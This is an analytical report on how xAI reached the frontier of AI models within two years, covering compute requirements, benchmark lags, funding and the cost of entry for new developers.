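# How xAI reached the AI frontier within two years, and what it shows about barriers to entry

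## xAI, frontier AI models and barriers to entry

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company. Elon Musk, who also runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and announced it to the public on 12 July of that year. It makes the Grok family of language models, the software behind a chatbot of the same name. On 17 February 2025 it released Grok 3, which rivalled the best models then available on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing one model with another). That was 19 months after the announcement and 23 months after the incorporation. The company has since changed its name twice and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, but it was xAI when it caught up with its rivals, and the old name serves best for the whole of its history.

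A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. In early 2023, very few organisations could make one. OpenAI, which released GPT-4 five days after xAI's incorporation, had existed since 2015, and Google had owned the AI laboratory DeepMind since 2014. Anthropic started only in 2021, but its founders brought experience from OpenAI. Each generation of models also cost far more than the last, which should have made the leaders harder to catch. xAI began with Musk and eleven researchers, and had no model or data centre. How it reached Grok 3 in under two years helps show how hard it is to become a leading AI developer and how long a leader can expect to stay ahead.

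### What a frontier model takes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer's computers feed the model passages from a very large collection of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjust the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

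After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on worked examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, suit this stage best.

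These later stages take a lot of work. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company gave the model supplemental training on engineering data and text generated by other models. It then used the previous model, Grok 4.5, to write new examples for supervised fine-tuning, removed the faulty ones with automated checks, and went on to reinforcement learning. A developer that already has a good model can therefore use it to make the next one, an advantage newcomers lack unless they can use somebody else's. In November 2026, when Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and was going through reinforcement learning, Musk said that engineers had spent considerable time just cleaning the fine-tuning data, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

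The usual measure of the size of all this is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP. For pre-training there is a good rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. (A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count.) Nvidia's H100, the chip much of the industry relied on in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that rate per chip. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about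 260 days to train the model. A hundred thousand would take less than three days if they were equally efficient, though efficiency is harder to maintain as a cluster grows.

Large numbers of chips are therefore useful, but they have to work together as one machine. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in March 2024, has 314 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 628 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes eight chips. Training takes many more, because the chips must also store the adjustments being made to the parameters. The chips constantly exchange results over a fast network, and a fault in one can halt the rest. Each H100 also draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not including power for the rest of the servers, the network and cooling.

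A new lab also needs researchers who can choose the mix of training text, the network's architecture and the learning rate, and who can judge from small trial runs whether those choices will still work at a thousand times the scale. A wrong guess can waste months on an expensive cluster. Published papers cover much of this, but researchers who have worked on a large training run have seen failures that nobody wrote up.

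### Two meanings of a barrier to entry

Whether these requirements amount to a "barrier to entry" depends on the definition. In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms keep earning high profits without attracting new competitors. In *The Organization of Industry* (1968), George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer has to bear but established firms did not.

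Suppose that a data centre and a training programme together cost $5 billion, and that a single supplier of frontier models would take in $8 billion after running costs, leaving a profit of $3 billion. A second supplier would force prices down, so that each took in only $4 billion. The newcomer would lose $1 billion on its investment, and because it can foresee this, it stays out. The $5 billion is a barrier to entry by Bain's definition, because the established firm keeps its profit without attracting a competitor, but not by Stigler's, because the established firm had to pay the same amount.

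Suppose the owners of books and newspapers let the first developer train on their text for free but charge every later developer $2 billion. That charge is a barrier by Stigler's test too. But a latecomer may instead pay less than its rivals did for the same capability, because it can buy better chips for the same money and read in a published paper what they spent years finding out.

xAI's arrival therefore means different things under the two definitions. By Bain's, it is evidence that whatever protected the leading developers was too weak to keep out this particular company, with this particular founder; it leaves open how the same obstacle would look to someone with a tenth of the money. By Stigler's, one would have to know what xAI paid for its position and compare that with what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paid for theirs. Bain's definition also fits the industry a little awkwardly.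 OpenAI and Anthropic were spending more than they earned when xAI entered, so the "high profits" were ones that investors hoped for. And building a good model is only part of entering a market. A company can reach the frontier and still fail to earn back what it spent getting there, a possibility that economic models of entry treat as central.

### The company from incorporation to December 2026

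The table's entries for most of the models and for the merger into SpaceX follow the list of announcements on SpaceXSI's website (SpaceXSI, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces the company |
| 3 November 2023 | Grok-1, first preview |
| 17 March 2024 | Publication of Grok-1's weights |
| 28 March 2024 | Grok-1.5 |
| 13 August 2024 | Grok-2 |
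| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 |
| 28 March 2025 | Merger with X, the social network |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 |
| 2 February 2026 | Merger into SpaceX |
| 12 June 2026 | Flotation of SpaceX on the stock market |
| 6 July 2026 | Change of name to SpaceXAI |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 |
| 14 August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor, a maker of coding software |
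| 21 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 |
| October 2026 | Change of name to SpaceX Super Intelligence |
| By early December 2026 | Grok 4.8 on trial with some users |

Sources differ on a few of these dates. The company's list dates the Grok 3 post 19 February 2025, two days after the launch, and lists Grok 4.5 under 16 July 2026, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that launch on 8 July. The name changes are more confusing. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* puts the first change in February 2026, when SpaceX bought the company, but the company announced the name SpaceXAI only on 6 July, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The second change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The evidence for the last entry in the table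 is thin. It comes from Head Topics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese summary of a Business Insider item.

xAI released Grok 3 before it merged with X and almost a year before it became part of SpaceX, so neither merger can explain how it caught up. Musk's other companies did help xAI before the mergers, however. X, for example, gave Grok its first users. The purchase of Cursor came after both mergers and can help explain only the models of 2026.

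### Four candidate explanations

Money is the most obvious explanation for how xAI caught up. The company had raised more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. If that money brought it level with its rivals, the barrier to entry is essentially capital, and anyone with similar backing can overcome it.

But money alone does not secure computing power. Chips also need a building, an electricity connection, cooling and a network, and even a well-funded company can wait years for these. xAI built the first part of Colossus, its data-centre complex in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Fast construction may therefore have been the decisive factor. That would make the case harder to repeat, because investors can provide money more easily than they can find people who can build that quickly and a place that will let them.

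A third possibility is that xAI hired the knowledge it needed. Igor Babuschkin, who led the founding researchers, had worked at Google DeepMind. If so, an established laboratory is protected only as long as its staff stay, and the number of newcomers depends on how many people have that knowledge and who can attract them.

Alternatively, xAI may have caught up because the methods for building frontier models had spread. Laboratories publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. A company can also train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, a practice known as distillation. Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's models. If xAI caught up mainly by borrowing methods, then catching up gets cheaper for everybody over time, and how quickly it does so depends a lot on how open the leading developers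 are.

All four were present at xAI, so its history alone is not enough to determine which of them mattered. If each is counted as either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and xAI is an example of only one. Nobody can observe the same company with the same researchers and a tenth of the money, or with the same money and a data centre that took three years to build.

The four factors also overlap in their effects. A developer's results depend roughly on the product of its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. If a company raises its compute tenfold and its efficiency twofold between two models, the product rises twentyfold, and on a logarithmic scale about 77% of the gain comes from compute and 23% from efficiency. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the number of chips and the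 length of the training run, but they have to infer efficiency from the result. Even a perfect split between the two would not show how much each factor contributed, because money and fast construction both act through compute, while experienced staff and borrowed methods both act through efficiency.

Several of these factors also share a cause. Musk's reputation and fortune helped xAI raise money, and the money and his reputation helped it attract researchers. Researchers with a track record in turn make investors more willing to invest. xAI also gets attention because it succeeded. Companies that had money and good people but still fell short are easier to overlook, although they are the better test of whether money and good people are enough.

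The order of xAI's own releases helps narrow the question. Grok-1, Grok-1.5 and Grok-2 all came out before Colossus was fully running in December 2024, so the company could make a competent model without it, and Colossus must have mattered mainly in the step from Grok-2 to Grok 3. Comparisons with companies that had only some of the four ingredients are more informative. Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek each differ from xAI in a useful way, though they differ in many other ways too. Statistical studies of many models can estimate how much of the difference in capability is associated with compute and how much with the developer, but they reveal little about any one firm. Economic theory can help identify which costs should deter a newcomer and which should not. All of this depends on first measuring how close Grok 3 came to the best models of February 2025, because trailing them by half a year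 would need much less explanation than drawing level.

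## How close xAI came to the leading models

Distance from the frontier is easiest to express as a lag. A Grok model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first model, from any developer, that scored at least as high.

Comparing models released a year or more apart requires a score that means the same thing for all of them. Single benchmarks are bad at this, because good models soon get nearly everything right and their scores bunch near the top. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and jointly estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary,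 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month.

### Working out the lag

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, has an ECI of 146.91 in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to score that high, reaching 147.06 on 16 April 2025, so Grok 4 lagged by 84 days, or 2.8 months. At the end of March, the record was 144.63, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

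o3's 0.15-point lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much, since Epoch's 90% interval for Grok 4 runs from 145.27 to 148.54. In an earlier edition of the index, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Grok 4 scored 147.42 and o3 scored 146.76. By those scores, the first model to match Grok 4 was o3-pro, which OpenAI released on 10 June, and the lag was 29 days. The scores differ between editions by less than one point because Epoch re-estimated them, but the lag is two-thirds shorter in the earlier edition.

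Grok 3's lag depends on which release date is used. Epoch lists it under 9 April 2025, apparently because outsiders could then run it through xAI's programming interface (API), but chatbot users had had it since 17 February. On 17 December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had passed Grok 3's score of 139.07, so the lag is 2.0 months from the launch or 3.7 months from Epoch's date. The launch date is the better measure of how fast xAI caught up, though using it assumes that the model did not change in between. xAI had promised daily updates, so the April version may have been a little better than the February one. But developers got Grok 3 without the reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, and that mode had produced its best launch results.

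The table gives the same calculation for every main Grok model in Epoch AI's data, with Grok 3 counted from its launch. The last column shows the gap in points to the best model on the day.

| Model | Date | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag (months) | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, December version | 12 December 2024 | 130.76 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
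| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 139.07 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.91 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.09 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 149.16 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.90 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.15 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

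The gap in points and the lag in months can rank models differently. Grok 4 was almost level with the best model in points but 2.8 months behind, because the record had hardly risen since April. Grok 3 was further behind in points but closer in time, because o1 had raised the record by six points at once, and any score within that range gives the same lag. Measuring the lag against Epoch's fitted trend line instead of individual records smooths out these jumps. By that method, Grok 3 was 3.7 months behind at its launch, Grok 4 was 1.7 months behind and Grok 4.6 was 7.0.

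A more serious objection is that these lags are measured between public releases, which makes a company that releases models quickly look closer to the leaders than it is. Grok 3 beat the models then available to the public on some tests, but Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, a newsletter post from the day after the launch, noted that the o3 results OpenAI had already announced were clearly better. OpenAI had shown those results on 20 December 2024, four months before it released o3. Counting o3 from then would raise Grok 4's lag from 2.8 months to 6.6. That figure is too high, because the December o3 was not quite the model OpenAI later sold, and xAI must also have had a working Grok 4 for some time before July. But the leaders' unreleased models were probably further ahead of xAI than the table suggests.

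### Results on individual tests in 2025

Most of the numbers at Grok 3's launch came from xAI. It published four language-model evaluations, while DeepSeek and Google had published 10 to 20 for comparable models, and Interconnects advised readers to treat the results with some caution for that reason. OpenAI staff objected that one chart scored Grok 3 on its most common answer over 64 attempts but showed only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. An xAI founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts.

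The best outside evidence at the time came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which also ranks chess players. On that scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Grok 3 entered at the top of every category, about 20 points ahead of the next model. By the rating formula, that lead means winning about 53% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Pro had also topped every category a few weeks before. Arena voters are known to favour models that seldom refuse requests, which suited Grok. GPT-4.5 drew level with Grok 3 in early March, and on 25 March, five weeks after Grok 3's launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro entered about 40 points above both.

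Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access, spent about two hours with Grok 3. He put it around the level of o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest model on sale, and slightly above DeepSeek-R1. His impression fits the ECI reasonably well. Interconnects agreed that Grok 3 was one of the best models available, but thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still trained theirs more efficiently. Grok 3 was evidently very large, and its size may have made up for weaker methods.

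Grok 4 has the stronger claim to have led. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of most major models, gave it 73 on its Intelligence Index in July 2025, against 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had never topped that index before, and it held the lead until GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR may skip some releases entirely, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but it did test Grok 4. Grok 4's time horizon was 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, and it led until GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Going by release dates, that lead also lasted 29 days. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, however, o3 and Claude Opus 4 were ahead of Grok 4.

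xAI's longest lead was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people solve fairly easily but models in 2025 mostly could not. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double the best previous result for a commercial model. GPT-5 did not beat that score, and Grok 4 led for three months until GPT-5 Pro scored 18.3% in October. xAI's last lead of the year was on the Arena, where Grok 4.1 took first place on 17 November 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced it the next day.

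xAI reached the frontier. In February 2025 it was two to four months behind on the ECI and slightly ahead in a large public vote. In July its Grok 4 scored 146.91 on the ECI, compared with 147.51 for o3-pro, the best model then on sale. Each score lies inside the other model's 90% interval, so the ECI scores don't reliably show which model was better.

### Why no Grok model holds an ECI record

Epoch AI lists 23 models, 10 without reasoning and 13 with it, that set a record on the index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None is a Grok model, which seems odd given Grok's leads in 2025.

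The way the index works explains most of this. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's ECI into an expected score, roughly

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a *k* of 0.3. A model at 147.5 should score about 32% on it and a model at 147.0 about 29%. A developer can easily make up three percentage points by training on similar tasks. With nearly 40 benchmarks, a model that is slightly behind overall will probably lead on several of them.

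Grok 4 was unusually good at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a lead too large for that kind of small difference to explain. But since its overall score was no higher than o3's, it must have done worse than o3 on other tests. Anyone who judged xAI by the puzzles alone would have wrongly thought it was well ahead of OpenAI.

Grok 3's absence is also partly due to how Epoch dates and classifies models. For simplicity, Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model. It dates Grok 3 to 9 April, so Grok 3's score of 139.07 is compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.63. If Epoch had used the launch date and classed Grok 3 as a model without reasoning, it would have beaten the record of 135.80 in that group. GPT-4.5, which scored 137.63 ten days later, would then not have set a record. xAI may therefore have briefly had the best model without reasoning, but three reasoning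 models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had already scored higher.

xAI thus led on particular tests, for periods ranging from a day to three months. It did not lead on the broadest index available, where Grok 4 at most came close to matching o3-pro for the four weeks before GPT-5 was released.

### Falling behind in 2026

Grok 4.20, in February 2026, was still about three months behind the leading models. The next model in Epoch's data, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored lower than Grok 4.20 and was more than eight months behind. Grok 4.5 narrowed the gap in July. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth, after Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it came within a point of Fable 5, but on DeepSWE, a test of fixing real software faults, it scored 53%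 against Fable 5's 70%. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it answered more questions correctly than Grok 4.3, but the rate of confident wrong answers rose from 25% to 54%.

A month later xAI seemed to have caught up again. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the new model 61 on its index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Grok 4.6 cost an average of 84 cents per task on the index, and no tested model scored higher for less money. SpaceXAI's own table compared Grok 4.6 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and showed it ahead of both on three of ten measures, one of them a test of legal work. The table left out Opus 5, which had come out less than three weeks earlier and beat Grok 4.6 on the other two of those three measures in Artificial Analysis' tests.

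Grok 4.6 did much worse on Epoch's index, the ECI, where it was 6.3 points behind Fable 5 and 4.9 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and its interval does not overlap with either of theirs. The Artificial Analysis index combined only nine benchmarks, and Grok 4.6 did best on the agentic ones, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The ECI covers more kinds of task, so it is the better guide to general capability, but the narrower index may well be more useful to a customer who wants an agent for office work.

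Artificial Analysis then changed its index, making the tests harder. On version 4.3.2, Grok 4.7, which xAI released on 21 September, scores 46, while Claude Opus 5.5, released a day later, scores 58. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, so xAI's move from two points behind the leader to twelve in about six weeks doesn't show how much ground it lost. The top score fell from 63 to 58 while the best models were improving, and Grok 4.7 is unlikely to be 15 points worse than the model it replaced.

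How close Grok 4.6 appears to the other leading models depends partly on how hard the tests are. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 88.4%, about the same as the others. On the harder version 3.0, by SpaceXAI's own figures, it scored 26%, against 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.1% for Fable 5. In an index of nine equally weighted tests, replacing version 2.1 with 3.0 would lower Grok 4.6's score by six or seven points and widen its gap behind GPT-5.6 Sol by almost a point. A few such replacements would turn a near tie into a clear deficit.

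The larger gap is still at least partly real. Tests that every leading model nearly passes cannot show how far apart the models are, and the ECI already had Grok 4.6 well behind in August, before the switch. Some of the twelve points must also come from the improvement between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but measuring how much would require scoring the August and September models on the same version. The same problem arose in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but the benchmark charts that OpenAI published that month used version 5.0.1. The rise from 58 to 65 therefore cannot be read as seven points of progress.

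Grok had also fallen behind on the Arena, where Grok 3 first became well known. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Arena's rankings for 23 to 29 November, lists no Grok model in the overall top ten. Grok 4.7 entered the separate web development ranking in 29th place, with 1639 points against 1822 for the leader, Fable 5.2. By the formula above, Grok 4.7 would win about 26% of contests between the two. The scores reflect voters' preferences in one kind of work, but a gap that large is hard to explain by taste.

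xAI's own management did not claim otherwise. On 10 November, when somebody on X asked Musk how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece," as IBTimes UK reported. Musk usually talks his products up, so the admission carries more weight than his forecasts do. In private he had been blunter, and earlier. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that in August, the month of Grok 4.6, he renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The president of the AI division, Mike Nicolls, told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to the same newspaper's reporting in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

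Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would exceed Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but he gave no test results to support this. Even if he is right, xAI would pass Opus 5.5 in January or February 2027, around four months after its release on 22 September 2026. Opus 5.5 was also no longer Anthropic's best model when he spoke, because Fable 5.2 had come out the day before. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, in The News International, quotes him as saying that Grok 4.8's evaluation results were "starting to climb". By early December, only some users had access to Grok 4.8, and no independent score had appeared.

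xAI can be said, with little qualification, to have reached the frontier, but it led only on particular tests at particular times, and it has not stayed at the frontier. Since the spring of 2026 it has mostly been six to eight months behind on the ECI. That is still close by the standards of most AI developers, but much further behind than it was in July 2025, when it had far less computing power.

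## What entry cost and who paid for it

By the end of 2024, xAI had raised a little over $12 billion. Half of that came on 23 December, when the data centre was already running and Grok 3, released eight weeks later, was well into training. xAI therefore probably reached the frontier on closer to $6 billion.

### Funding before and after Grok 3

xAI started small. By early December 2023 it had sold about $135 million of shares, out of a planned $1 billion, and Musk had said that the investors in X would own a quarter of the company. The first large round, called Series B, came in May 2024. Investors put in $6 billion, and Musk valued the company at $18 billion before their investment, as Fortune (2024) reported. They thus got a quarter of a 14-month-old company that had almost no revenue.

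| Date | Form | Amount | Main sources of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2023 | Shares | $0.1 billion | Not disclosed |
| May 2024 | Series B shares | $6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity, Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Kingdom Holding |
| December 2024 | Series C shares | $6 billion | BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia Capital, Nvidia |
| *February 2025* | *Release of Grok 3* | | |
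| July 2025 | Shares | $5 billion | SpaceX ($2 billion) and others |
| July 2025 | Loans and notes | $5 billion | Lenders, through Morgan Stanley |
| October 2025 | Chip leasing (planned) | Up to $20 billion | Nvidia (up to $2 billion), other investors and lenders |
| January 2026 | Series E shares | $20 billion | Valor, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia, Tesla ($2 billion) |

Excluding the leasing plan, xAI raised about $30 billion in the year after Grok 3, two and a half times what it had raised in the two years before the model's release. That money paid for Grok 4 and Colossus 2, so it cannot explain how the company caught up.

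Under the leasing plan described in press reports, a separate company would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion in loans, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, which would not have to pay for them up front. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips and lease them to somebody else, so repayment depended at least as much on the value of the hardware as on Grok's success.

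The accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its flotation prospectus, allow a rough check on these announcements. They treat SpaceX, X and xAI as one group throughout. The group raised $12.3 billion more from selling shares in 2024 than in 2023, which matches xAI's two rounds in 2024. The proceeds rose by another $5.7 billion in 2025, to at least $18 billion, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were $7.4 billion higher than a year before. If xAI accounted for nearly all of this, about $13 billion of the round announced in January 2026 had already arrived in 2025.

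Borrowing is harder to assign. Proceeds from debt and similar financing for SpaceX's AI division rose by $16.1 billion in 2025, but repayments also rose, by $6.8 billion, and X still had loans of its own. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan meant to last until permanent financing is in place) and used it to pay off debts of both X and xAI. These included xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. The new loan's rate was 4.58%, which saves SpaceX about $79 million a year for each billion dollars of those notes repaid. Lenders evidently still regarded xAI on its own as a risky borrower, even after Grok 3.

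### xAI's finances in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX reports Grok, X and the data centres together as its AI segment. The table's figures up to March 2026 come from the SpaceX prospectus. Second-quarter capital spending comes from S&P Global (2026) and the operating loss from Fortune (2026). Third-quarter capital spending comes from *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) and the operating profit from The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

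| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 7.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.6 | −1.3 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.6 | +0.4 | 16.4 |

Including X distorts the figures for the early years. The 2023 loss is almost entirely a $3.8 billion write-off of the Twitter brand, which had nothing to do with language models. X's advertising, subscriptions and data licences brought in substantially all of the revenue in 2023 and 2024, so xAI reached the frontier with almost no sales of its own. X's income also offsets xAI's costs in these accounts, so xAI's own loss in 2024 may well have been larger than the segment's.

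Even with Grok added, the segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third below what Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At the end of 2025, only about 900,000 people paid for a Grok subscription, while 4.1 million paid for an X subscription.

Capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips, is a better guide to the AI effort. X and xAI together had under half a billion dollars of it in 2023, so most of the $5.6 billion in 2024 must have gone into Colossus. Research and development spending rose from $186 million in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025, growing about 27-fold in two years, as capital spending did. Machines accounted for most of the $3.9 billion increase in 2025, with about 43% coming from depreciation on chips and 37% from cloud computing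 and other infrastructure. Only 20% was pay and overheads.

### An estimate of the price of entry

To match what xAI had done by February 2025, a newcomer in 2023 would have had to rent some computing power for its early models, then build a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and train a large model on it. The estimate below assumes round figures for prices at the time and does not use xAI's actual costs.

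| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in servers | 100,000 at $32,000 each | $3.2 billion |
| Network and storage | $6,000 per chip | $0.6 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 150 megawatts at $6 million each | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | 150 megawatts for six months at $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.05 billion |
| Staff | 200 people for two years at $750,000 a year | $0.3 billion |
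| Rented computing for earlier models | 20,000 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour | $0.4 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $5.5 billion** |

The price of the chips affects the total most. At $25,000 per chip, the total falls to about $4.8 billion, and at $40,000 it rises to about $6.3 billion. Doubling the staff would add only $0.3 billion.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that the estimate is about right. The AI segment's capital spending and research and development totaled $7.5 billion in 2023 and 2024. At least $0.3 billion of that is depreciation on chips already counted in capital spending, so actual spending was about $7.1 billion at most. That figure still includes spending on X's own engineers and servers, and on the chips xAI was buying to double the cluster. A fair estimate of the cost of entry at the start of 2025 is therefore $5 billion to $7 billion, excluding the cost of selling the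 product.

Published training costs are far lower. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. Grok 3 would have cost about $430 million if 100,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Both figures cover only the computing time used to train the model. But xAI could not have rented 100,000 connected H100s for three months from anyone in 2024, so it had to pay for the whole cluster, which it could then use for later models too. Comparing a company's cash with the price of a training run therefore underestimates the barrier roughly tenfold.

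### How the price has risen since

In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that rate held, the successor to a run that cost $430 million in February 2025 would cost about $2.1 billion in December 2026. No developer has published costs that would confirm this extrapolation.

The price of a whole computing complex has risen further, mainly because the complexes are much bigger. xAI's first 100,000 chips needed about 0.15 gigawatts. By the end of September 2026 SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a stockbroker's note, puts the cost of one gigawatt at around $30–50 billion. The hardware and building in the estimate above work out at about $31 billion per gigawatt, so the cost per gigawatt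 has not changed dramatically, but an entrant needs many more gigawatts.

SpaceX's actual spending fits this. Capital spending on AI from 2023 to September 2026 was $58.7 billion, or about $35 billion for each gigawatt installed by then, although some of that money has gone into buildings and chips not yet in use. The $7 billion that covered everything up to Grok 3 would now buy 0.14 to 0.23 gigawatts. SpaceX planned to have up to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and to add around 10 more in 2027.

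A newcomer may need far less than that. SpaceX rents out a large share of its computing, and Grok was six to eight months behind on the ECI in 2026 despite the expansion, so a company could aim for Grok's present position with less. But even one-third of a gigawatt would cost $10–17 billion, compared with the roughly $6.1 billion that xAI and X together had spent on buildings and chips by the end of 2024.

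### Renting the machines to competitors

The cost of entry is less of a deterrent if a failed entrant can recover most of it. Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost. Of the estimated $5.5 billion, only about $0.75 billion, spent on wages, electricity and rented computing, was certain to be sunk. The rest went into things that another developer could use.

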